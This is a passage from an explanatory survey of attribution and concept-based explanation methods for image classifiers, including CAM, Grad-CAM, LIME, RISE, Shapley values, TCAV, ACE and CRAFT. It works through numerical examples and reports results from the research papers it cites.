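Their averages are 1 and 0.5. If the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the score is (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0.5) = 1.5. Multiplying each map by its weight and adding the results gives

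[[8, 0], [0, −2]],

whose mean is 6/4 = 1.5. The top left of the image raised the score for "cat" and the bottom right lowered it. (Zhou and colleagues define the pooled value as a sum instead of an average, so their map adds up to the score.) A bias would belong to no position, so they set it to zero, which had almost no effect on accuracy.

A map for one class can still mislead, because the network's answer depends on how the classes compare. If the weights for "dog" are 1 and 3, its map is [[4, 0], [0, 6]] and its score is 2.5, so the network ranks "dog" above "cat". Subtracting the "dog" map from the "cat" map gives [[4, 0], [0, −8]], whose mean, −1, is the difference between the two scores. The top-left value for "cat" falls from 8 to 4 because that part of the image also contributes 4 to the map for "dog".

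CAM's division of the score is exact only among positions in the grid of the last convolutional layer, and it does not trace any part of the score to particular pixels. By the rule in the first section, each position in that layer of VGG-16 has a receptive field of 196×196 pixels in a 224×224 image. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph to make a heatmap therefore wrongly implies that each value comes only from the pixels directly beneath it.

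Class activation mapping also needs a suitable architecture, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG with a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear layer, then retrained the networks. They also removed the last few layers of GoogLeNet, which enlarged its map from 7×7 to 14×14. This raised its top-5 classification error from 11.3% to 13.2%, but lowered its error in the box-drawing task from 49.3% to 43.0%. Gradient maps from GoogLeNet had an error of 50.6% on the same task.

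With more elaborate rules for drawing boxes, the error on the official test images fell to 37.1%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. These results show that CAM locates objects well without location labels. They are weaker evidence that it explains the network's classifications, because a network may rely on something outside the object's box.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks whose last feature maps don't pass straight through average pooling to a linear layer. Such networks have no single weight wₖ connecting a unit to a class, so they use an average gradient instead:

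αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂score / ∂Aₖ(i, j).

They then combine the feature maps as CAM does and set negative values to zero:

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

In the previous example, each position enters the average with a factor of 1/4, so the gradients at every position are 2/4 = 0.5 for the first unit and −1/4 = −0.25 for the second. The weighted sum is [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]], a quarter of the CAM. Rescaling the heatmap's brightness removes this factor. On CAM's scale, the map before the ReLU is [[8, 0], [0, −2]]. The ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, leaving [[8, 0], [0, 0]], whose mean is 2 rather than 1.5 and so no longer equals the score.

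The lost information can determine how the network classifies the image. If the 2 in the second feature map were 20, the score for "cat" would fall from 1.5 to (2 × 1) − (1 × 5) = −3, but the Grad-CAM heatmap would be the same. A bright area therefore doesn't show that the class received a high score.

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by arguing that negative values probably belong to other classes. In their ablation on the box-drawing task, removing it raised the top-1 error from 59.7% to 75.0%. But this error is a poor measure of how well a map divides a score. It fell slightly, from 59.7% to 58.2%, when they replaced every gradient with its absolute value, which counted evidence against a class as evidence for it. They note that the task hardly tests whether a map distinguishes classes, since most ImageNet photographs contain only one.

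In the main tests on VGG-16, Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation error was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for CAM and 61.1% for gradient maps. CAM had the lower top-5 error, 45.1% against 46.4%, even though its modified network was a worse classifier. Grad-CAM is more practical because it needs no retraining and takes only a forward pass and a partial backward pass, which helps to explain why it has largely replaced CAM.

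### What Grad-CAM loses in resolution

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14×14 positions, so each value in a Grad-CAM heatmap covers a block of 16×16 pixels. The smooth outlines of a typical heatmap come from interpolation between these values. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which the method missed some bicycles, and they suggest that the frames were too thin for the grid.

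Earlier layers have finer grids, but their units respond to simpler patterns that many classes share. Maps made from progressively earlier layers were worse at locating the chosen class. In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM distinguished the cat from the dog in the last group of blocks but failed in groups where the feature maps had not yet shrunk to their final size.

Guided Grad-CAM recovers detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation. It can show stripes and ears inside the region for "tiger cat". But the Grad-CAM paper also reports that guided backpropagation gives almost identical pictures for "cat" and "dog". Any information about the class in the combined picture must therefore come mostly from the coarse map, so the sharp lines shouldn't be taken as a detailed division of the score.

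### When position matters after the last convolution

Grad-CAM gives a unit the same weight at every position, which is correct if average pooling follows. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position, and averaging these weights can give a position's contribution the wrong sign. Suppose a single unit has the feature map [[4, 0], [0, 2]], and the weights for a class are 3 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The score is (3 × 4) + (−1 × 2) = 10. Grad-CAM's average gradient is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and its map is [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. The bottom right appears as support for the class although it lowered the score.

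HiResCAM, which Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin introduced in 2020, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, then adds up the products over all units. In the example this gives [[12, 0], [0, −2]], which adds up to 10. Like CAM, it divides the score exactly (apart from any bias) if only one linear layer follows. The name is misleading, since the grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

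Many networks have more than one layer after the last convolution. Zheng, Helian and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence*, applied CAM variants to a network that counts bacterial colonies and has a hidden layer of 500 neurons before its class scores. Each unit's effect in such a network depends on position, so Grad-CAM's averaging is only approximate. HiResCAM is not exact either, because the hidden layer has ReLUs and biases. HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the activation, so it can miss a contribution where a ReLU has switched off, as in the one-input example.

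Two other variants depart further from dividing a class score. Score-CAM doesn't use gradients. It masks the photograph with each feature map in turn and weights the map by the class score of the masked image, which requires a separate forward pass for every map. Eigen-CAM, one of the methods Zheng and colleagues describe, displays the main pattern of variation in the feature maps. It doesn't use a class score, so it cannot show why the network chose one class over another.

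### How the methods compare

Integrated gradients and LRP both assign values to pixels. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) describes integrated gradients as very fine-grained, while LRP tends to group relevance by feature. LRP also takes less computation, needing one forward and one backward pass according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

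| Method | What it divides | Do the shares add up? | Resolution | Cost | Arbitrary choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Nothing; it averages sensitivities | No | Pixels | One forward and one backward pass per noisy copy | Amount of noise, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | Change in output between baseline and image | Yes, apart from sampling error | Pixels | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Baseline, path |
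| LRP | Class score | Approximately; biases and the ε rule absorb some | Pixels | One forward and one backward pass | Rule for each layer, treatment of biases and skip connections |
| CAM | Class score | Yes, apart from any bias | Last feature maps, often 14×14 or smaller | One forward pass, plus retraining if the architecture is unsuitable | Method of enlarging the map |
| Grad-CAM | No exact quantity; it combines feature maps by average gradient | No | Chosen layer's feature maps | One forward and a partial backward pass | Layer, averaging, final ReLU, method of enlarging the map |
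| HiResCAM | Class score, if one linear layer follows | Yes in that case, apart from any bias; otherwise not in general | Chosen layer's feature maps | One forward and a partial backward pass | Layer, method of enlarging the map |

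## What happens to the decision when parts of the image are covered?

Gradients and relevance rules use the inner workings of a network to estimate how much each part of an image matters. A more direct test is to cover a part, run the network again and see how the answer changes. Because this requires only the network's output, it works on any classifier. But the results depend on which parts researchers choose to cover together and what they put in their place.

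### Sliding a grey square over the image

Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In the resulting heatmap, low values mark the regions the classification depended on. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the network's top prediction was "Pomeranian" at most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible.

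The test can also show that a network's answer depends most on something other than the feature it detects most strongly. In a photograph of a car, the most active unit in the fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. In a third photograph, the most active unit responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog.

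Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects and doesn't just use their surroundings. Their three examples support this conclusion for those photographs but don't show how often it holds.

They also covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared how the network's activations changed. If the network treats all left eyes alike, hiding the left eye should change the activations similarly in every photograph. In layer 5, their measure of how much the changes differed between photographs was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen parts. This gap almost disappeared in layer 7, perhaps because later layers mainly distinguish breeds.

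### Replacing a patch with plausible content

A grey square removes information but adds a grey square, which few photographs contain. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced each patch with pixels that could plausibly have been there. Their method, prediction difference analysis, works as follows:

1. Choose a patch of 10×10 pixels and look at the pixels around it, within a window of 14×14.
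2. Use a statistical model of how neighbouring pixels vary together to draw ten possible fillings for the patch.
3. Run the network on all ten versions and average the probability of the class.
4. Compare this average, q, with the original probability, p.
5. Repeat for every position, and give each pixel the average result of all the patches that contain it.

The comparison in step 4 uses odds:

evidence = log₂[p / (1 − p)] − log₂[q / (1 − q)].

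If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1, and the evidence is the difference between their base-2 logarithms, 2 − 0 = 2. A negative result means that replacing the patch made the class more likely. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the bird's face supported GoogLeNet's correct answer, but parts of its body counted against that answer. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body was evidence for the network's second-ranked class, "white wolf".

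They also compared maps for class scores with maps for probabilities. When AlexNet's three highest-scoring classes were all elephants, the score maps looked similar because the three kinds share most of their features. The probability maps differed, and showed that the network distinguished the three kinds by their ears.

Testing ten fillings at every position in a 224×224 image requires about 460,000 runs of the network. The analysis took 20 minutes per image for AlexNet and 70 minutes for VGG-16.

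### Fitting a linear model to many covered images

Covering several patches together can show effects that covering them one at a time can't. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then greys out a different random set of superpixels in each of many copies of the image.

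For each altered copy z, a list z′ records a 1 for every visible superpixel and a 0 for every grey one. LIME then looks for a simple model g that predicts the network's class probability f(z) from this list:

explanation = arg min [Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)], with g(z′) = w₀ + Σ wⱼz′ⱼ.

The weight wⱼ is the importance of superpixel j. The factor πₓ(z) makes copies that resemble the original image x count for more, and Ω(g) limits how many superpixels the explanation may use. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed ten when they explained why an Inception network had taken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The superpixels that LIME selected included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. (A later section covers LIME's best-known example, a classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow.)

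The linear model may fit badly if superpixels affect the answer only in combination, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well it fits. Superpixels cannot explain some behaviour at all, such as a classifier labelling every sepia photograph "retro". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure is itself uncertain, partly because the copies are chosen at random, so a second run can give different weights.

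### Averaging random masks

LIME's heatmap can be no finer than its superpixels, whose borders may not match the regions the network uses. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used random masks instead. They switched each cell of a 7×7 grid on or off with equal probability, enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifted it by a random amount and darkened the image wherever the mask was off. The importance of pixel λ is

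S(λ) ≈ (1 / (E[M] · N)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ).

Here N is the number of masks, f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the class probability for image I under mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is how visible pixel λ is under that mask, and E[M] is the average visibility, which is 0.5 in this case. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes many such methods in common terms, points out that if every mask either fully showed or fully hid each pixel, S(λ) would be the average class probability over the masks that show pixel λ.

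An irrelevant pixel doesn't score zero in a RISE heatmap, so only the differences between scores within a heatmap are meaningful. For example, if the probability of "dog" is 1 whenever the dog's face is visible and 0 otherwise, the face scores 1. Every background pixel scores 0.5, because the face is visible in half of the masks that show that pixel.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a ResNet-50 that predicted "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The heatmap for "cow" was brightest over the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, though the heatmap can't confirm this. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, but some heatmaps were still noisy. RISE did better than LIME and a sliding square on tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance, which a later section examines.

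### Searching for the smallest region

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced random masks with a search by gradient descent. In their "deletion game", the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the classification:

m* = arg min [λ Σ(1 − m) + f(image with mask m)].

The mask m is 1 where the image stays intact and 0 where the method blurs it completely. The first term is the blurred area, and λ sets its weight relative to the class probability f. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the probability high. The search took 300 steps per image, which is far fewer runs of the network than RISE, but it needs the network's gradients.

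In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the deletion mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand reduced the label's probability more than blurring the jar of sauce did. Fong and Vedaldi found that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce seem to contain more spoons than jars. They also used the masks to test whether animals' faces generally matter more than their feet. Across 3,558 images, the masks on average covered eyes more heavily than feet in all 76 animal classes.

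The size of the region depends on λ, which has no natural value. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) therefore fixed the area and searched for the mask that gave the highest class score. They repeated this for several areas and chose the smallest one that reached the original image's score. For a photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole. The rest of the photograph may have contained evidence against "porcupine", or the search may have found a shape that happened to raise the score.

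*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) has a similar goal and finds a set of superpixels that is enough on its own to preserve the network's prediction.

### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a score of 1 if the ears or the whiskers are visible, and 0 if neither is. Sliding a square across the image to cover one cue at a time leaves the score at 1, so neither cue appears to matter. If the network instead needs both cues, covering either one reduces the score to 0, and each appears to account for the whole score.

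Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both results by averaging over every possible order, like the Shapley–Shubik method in the previous section. Here the order is the one in which we uncover the regions of the image. If the ears come first, they raise the score from 0 to 1 and the whiskers add nothing. In the opposite order, the whiskers get the credit. Each cue therefore gets ½. For M regions, the share of region i is

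φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets of regions that exclude i, |S| is the number of regions in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

The table shows each method's results for both versions of the example. The RISE and LIME results are calculated assuming that each cue is visible half the time and that all four combinations count equally.

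| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when one cue is covered | 0 for each | 1 for each |
| RISE score | 1 for each cue, 0.75 for the background | 0.5 for each cue, 0.25 for the background |
| LIME weight | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| Smallest region to delete | Both cues | One cue |
| Smallest region to preserve | One cue | Both cues |

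Shapley values share the score fairly but are the same in both cases, whereas the smallest regions differ. LIME's weights happen to match the Shapley values here, but in the first case its model predicts a score of 1.25 for the uncovered image, when the true score is 1.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a particular choice of πₓ(z) makes LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly. They also proved that, among methods that give each region a share and add the shares up, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing region gets a share of zero, and a region's share never falls when the model changes so that the region contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other regions.

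### What Shapley values cost

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of regions. With 50 regions there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and scoring them all at a thousand images per second would take over 35,000 years. Researchers therefore score only a sample of them. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divided one photograph into 247 regions and used 50,000 samples. Each thousand samples took roughly an hour, which implies about 50 hours for one image, although the calculation also measured how pairs of regions interact.

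Another approach is to train a second network to predict the values. *FW-Shapley* (2025) reports explaining 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds this way, on datasets of small images such as CIFAR-10. The accuracy of the predictions is hard to check because the true values are impractical to compute.

Every covering method takes more computation on larger images. If the patches stay the same size, an image 32 times as wide and high has 1,024 times as many. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) avoids most of this extra computation by refining only some regions. On artificial images with one target each, it needed 168 runs at a width of 256 pixels and at most 222 at 8,192. With up to 16 targets, it needed up to 772.

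### Covered images look like nothing in the training data

The main objection to all these methods is that networks never see half-covered photographs in training. When the probability of "dog" falls, the network may have lost the evidence for a dog, or it may be reacting to a grey patch with sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if only an oval part of an image is visible against a plain background, the network may classify it as a balloon.

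Methods that search for a mask are especially vulnerable to artefacts, because optimisation favours any change that alters the network's answer. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's early tests, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp patterns to the sky instead of removing a pole. They reduced the problem by smoothing the mask, shifting it slightly at random, and using blur instead of a constant colour. They then simplified the finished masks and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class probabilities fell quickly with all three, which suggests that the masks cover regions that matter and don't just exploit one kind of filling.

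Filling the gap with plausible content answers the objection more directly. Prediction difference analysis did this with a simple model of neighbouring pixels, and an image generator can fill much larger gaps convincingly. But plausible content can restore the evidence that the researcher wanted to remove. If one of a dog's ears is covered, the generator will probably fill in another ear, and the classification won't change even if the network relied on ears. Zintgraf and colleagues accept a version of this limitation, because in their method a region counts only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings.

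The opposite error is also possible. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain that if the filling depends on what is visible, Shapley values can give credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose a classifier recognises cows by their outline alone. Because cows usually stand on grass, a generator that sees only the grass often paints a cow into the gap. The score then rises, and the grass gets credit that it would not get with grey filling. That credit is a mistake if we want to know what the network computes, but not if we want to know what the visible pixels reveal about its likely answer.

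### Changing the content until the label changes

Covering a region shows that the network needed something there, but not what change would have led to a different answer. A counterfactual image shows this by changing the photograph just enough for the network to give it another label, such as "dog" instead of "cat". If lengthening the animal's muzzle is enough, the shape of the muzzle affects the decision. A heatmap could highlight the muzzle, but it couldn't show whether its shape or its colour mattered.

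This definition, taken literally, also fits adversarial examples, but their almost invisible changes don't show which visible features separate cats from dogs. The search therefore has to be limited to realistic images, usually with a generator. If the generator changes several features at once, such as the muzzle and the fur, further edits are needed to find which one changed the label.

Covering and editing an image overlap. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes LIME's partly greyed images as "counterfactual-like variants" of the original. Zeiler and Fergus's image of a Pomeranian, which the network classified as a tennis ball when the square hid the dog's face, also fits this description. In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues edited image content by removing concepts to check LINE's labels for units. Comparing the class scores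 before and after such an edit would test whether the network's decision depended on the concept.

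## How can an explanation show what the network saw as well as where?

A heatmap that is bright over a dog's head doesn't show whether the network used the fur, the shape of the ears or the collar, even if covering the head changes the label. Researchers can find out by applying attribution to hidden units, or to directions in a layer's activations, and then using pictures, example images or words to show what each unit or direction represents.

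### Attribution to hidden units

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, estimated the contribution of every activation in a hidden layer of GoogLeNet by multiplying it by its gradient. This gives one number for each unit at each position. Suppose that for a photograph of a Labrador only two positions and three units matter, with these products:

| | Fur unit | Floppy-ear unit | Collar unit | Total for the position |
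|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Neck | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total for the unit | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The right-hand column is an ordinary heatmap, calculated as in HiResCAM, and is equally bright over the head and the neck. The bottom row gives each unit's share but no positions. Only the individual entries show that the ears contributed at the head and the collar at the neck.

The article shows a feature visualisation of each unit to make it recognisable. It uses pictures rather than names because names lose detail. For instance, GoogLeNet has several units for floppy ears, which seem to respond to ears of different lengths and droopiness. A layer has too many entries to read one by one, so the article also groups units and positions that are active together. These groups have to be recalculated for each image.

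This approach assumes that a unit means the same thing in every image, but a polysemantic unit can mean different things in different images. In the network that Park and colleagues trained on images of nerve cells, single channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two parts of a cell. A large share for such a channel doesn't show which of the two mattered. Directions from a sparse autoencoder separated cell structures better than the channels did.

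The approach also assumes that multiplying an activation by its gradient gives a fair estimate of its contribution. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers this safe between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear. For layers further apart, the article relies on its authors' experience that attribution to high-level features is more consistent than attribution to pixels.

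### Activation atlases

The method above explains one photograph at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of what a layer represents across a whole dataset. They built one for InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet training images through the network, and for each image record the activations of all the layer's units at one random position.
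2. Use an algorithm that places similar sets of activations close together to arrange the million records on a plane.
3. Divide the plane into a grid and average the activations in each cell.
4. Make a feature visualisation of each average.
5. Label each cell with the class that its activations support most, again using activation times gradient.

In step 4, the image should activate the units in the same proportions as the average v. If h is the activations that the image produces, the optimiser maximises

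(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ = (h · v) cosⁿθ,

where θ is the angle between h and v. For example, with n = 2, an image with h · v = 10 and cos θ = 0.5 scores 2.5, while one with h · v = 6 and cos θ = 0.9 scores about 4.9. The second image wins because it activates fewer units that have nothing to do with v.

The atlas of module mixed4c has a region of animal heads that leads into fur, then legs on various kinds of ground, then sand and water. Sand and water are separate there, and both support the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last module, a single cell combines them.

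Comparing the cells that support two similar classes suggested ways to fool the network. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to show a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but it supported "baseball" most strongly. The researchers guessed that the network was using the same feature for the teeth and for a baseball's red stitching. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the top label changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

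Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The label changed to the class they had predicted in about two images out of five, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether the patches worked just by hiding the animal. Patches designed by an optimiser are much more reliable, but these came from people's reading of the atlas. The success of these patches suggests that the reading was partly correct, although it doesn't show how much the network relies on the baseball-like feature when it classifies real sharks. The researchers picked the examples by hand, tested only one network and found that the atlas didn't reveal an effective patch for many pairs of classes.

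An atlas can also mislead because averaging may hide a feature that is rare within its cell. The layout depends on the algorithm's settings, and a path that looks smooth on the plane, such as from one fruit to many, may not be smooth in the layer itself. Two networks' atlases are hard to compare because similar features end up in different places.

### Testing a concept chosen in advance

Someone who wants to know whether stripes matter for "zebra" might search an atlas for a long time. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a direct test called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors:

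1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Record the activations of both sets in a chosen layer and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept images. This is the concept direction.
4. For each photograph x of a zebra, calculate how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v:

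S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

5. Count how often the score rises:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

Here f(x) is the layer's activations and h is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four photographs are (1, 0), (2, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, −2), S(x) is 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The average of S(x) is only 0.05, but the score doesn't reflect this because it ignores the size of each effect.

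Any two sets of images produce a direction, even if both are random, and a meaningless direction can get an extreme score. If only a linear layer follows the one being tested, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so S(x) has the same sign for all of them and the TCAV score is almost always exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, and tighten the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

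The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a kind of aneurysm typical of moderate cases had a fairly high score for the mild grade. This fits the network's tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew roughly what the networks had learned. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture. The word always matched the label in one training set and was less reliable in the others. The researchers then tested the networks on pictures without words to see which cue they relied on. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the picture's TCAV score was high. For cucumbers,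 the networks trained with less reliable words did better on the pictures without words, and the picture's TCAV score was higher too. However, most concepts that people want to test are harder to separate than a picture and a printed word.

### What a concept direction can get wrong

A direction represents whatever the example images have in common, which may be more than the intended concept. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how closely their activations aligned with a direction for "CEO". Pinstripes came first, probably because the example photographs for "CEO" showed suits and ties. Sorting can reveal such a bias, but the significance test can't, because it changes only the random images from run to run. Any accidental feature the concept images share therefore affects every run.

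The linear classifier in step 2, like those that Zeiler and Fergus trained on each layer, may pick up information that the rest of the network ignores. In principle, TCAV excludes such information because S(x) is zero for a direction that doesn't affect the score, but this fails if the direction mixes two features. Suppose one unit measures stripes, another measures grass, and the score for "zebra" depends only on grass, with gradient (0, 1). The pure stripe direction (1, 0) gives S(x) = 0. If the striped objects in the examples often stand on grass, the classifier's direction might instead be (0.8, 0.6), so S(x) = 0.6 for every photograph and stripes get a TCAV score of 1.

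Like a gradient map, TCAV measures how sensitive the class score is to a concept, not how much the concept contributed to that score, so a photograph with no red in it can still raise the TCAV score for "red".

### Letting the network suggest the concepts

TCAV tests only concepts that somebody has thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, developed ACE, which takes its concepts from the images. They applied it to Inception-V3:

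1. Take 50 training images of one class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to hold objects and the small ones textures.
2. Resize every segment to fit the network and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters with similar activations, and keep the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre.
4. Discard clusters that are too small or come from too few images.
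5. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and calculate its TCAV score.

Thirty people picked the segment that didn't belong from sets of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. People therefore also saw a likeness among segments that the network represents similarly, although they often described the same cluster in different words.

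To test whether the concepts matter, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 new images. Without the five most important concepts, the network misclassified over 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Some of these errors may have occurred because images with missing pieces look unnatural, which is also a problem with other covering methods. In the reverse test, the researchers started with none of the concepts and added the top five, which restored about 80% of the original accuracy.

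The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training images the researchers checked. A common concept is not necessarily important, since asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and ACE rated it unimportant. The researchers also scattered segments from each class's top four concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, so recognising those classes hardly depends on how the parts are arranged.

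ACE assigns each segment to only one cluster, and it can split what people see as one concept into several. It found three separate kinds of ocean surface, for example, and the researchers don't know whether the network treats them differently. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, allow an image region to contain several concepts at once. They cut random crops from images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, and record the average activation of each unit. They then approximate the table of activations A as

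A ≈ UWᵀ,

where each column of W is a concept direction, each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains, and neither can contain negative numbers. If two concepts have the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains 2 of the first and 1 of the second. Because the amounts can't be negative, concepts only add to one another and never cancel.

If a concept makes no sense to people, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and repeats the process in an earlier layer, where the concept's parts may still be separate. It measures each concept's importance with Sobol indices, which estimate how much of the variation in the output comes from varying that concept, alone or together with others. Unlike TCAV, CRAFT doesn't rely on gradients to measure importance, which are often noisy. CRAFT also produces a separate heatmap for each concept.

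A ResNet-50, for example, labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". Fel and colleagues used CRAFT to find two main concepts behind the mistake, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest that ski pants are linked to "shovel" because people often wear them to shovel snow. CRAFT calculates where each concept appears and how important it is, but the names and the explanation about snow are the researchers' interpretation of a few crops.

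### Following the relevance of one unit

Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends layer-wise relevance propagation to produce a separate heatmap for each hidden unit. It pauses the backward pass at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit but one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. In the Labrador example, keeping only the floppy-ear unit would send its relevance of 3 back to the pixels that activated it. Repeating this for every unit in the layer and adding up the heatmaps gives the ordinary heatmap.

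The method also illustrates each unit with the images in which that unit was most relevant, instead of those that activated it most. If a unit responds to both ears and leather seats but only ears affect the score for "Labrador", its most relevant images for that class will show ears. This helps distinguish a feature that the network used from one that was merely present, but relevance still depends on the rules chosen for each layer.

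SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, makes a network's units searchable. It collects the images that best represent each unit, uses a network such as CLIP to convert each image into a list of numbers, and averages the lists. CLIP also converts text into such lists, so a researcher can type "ruler" and find the units whose averages are closest to it. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to compare a melanoma classifier with the ABCDE rule, a checklist that doctors use to judge moles. Polysemantic units remain a problem, because if a unit responds to both cats and cars, its average may not be close to the list for either.

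### Explanations in words

Yamauchi and colleagues' method, TEXTER, also produces text. It starts from their MACO picture of the six units that contributed most to a prediction, as measured by integrated gradients. It then converts the network's activations for this picture into CLIP's format and selects the closest of about 130 short descriptions that two language models wrote for the predicted class. For a photograph of a cat, TEXTER chose "whisker spots", while an earlier method that compares the whole photograph with the descriptions chose "cushions".

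Comparing the descriptions with TEXTER's own visualisations favours TEXTER, but the earlier method did better when the researchers compared them with the original photographs. In a more independent test, the researchers used another network to find the region each description refers to. They gradually added these regions to a blank image and measured the class score, so a higher result means the regions mattered more. They also deleted the regions from the photograph, where a lower result means the same.

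| Network | Descriptions chosen by | Adding regions | Deleting regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Chance | 0.469 | 0.278 |
| | Earlier method | 0.476 | 0.274 |
| | TEXTER | 0.508 | 0.246 |
| ResNet-50 | Chance | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| | Earlier method | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| | TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |

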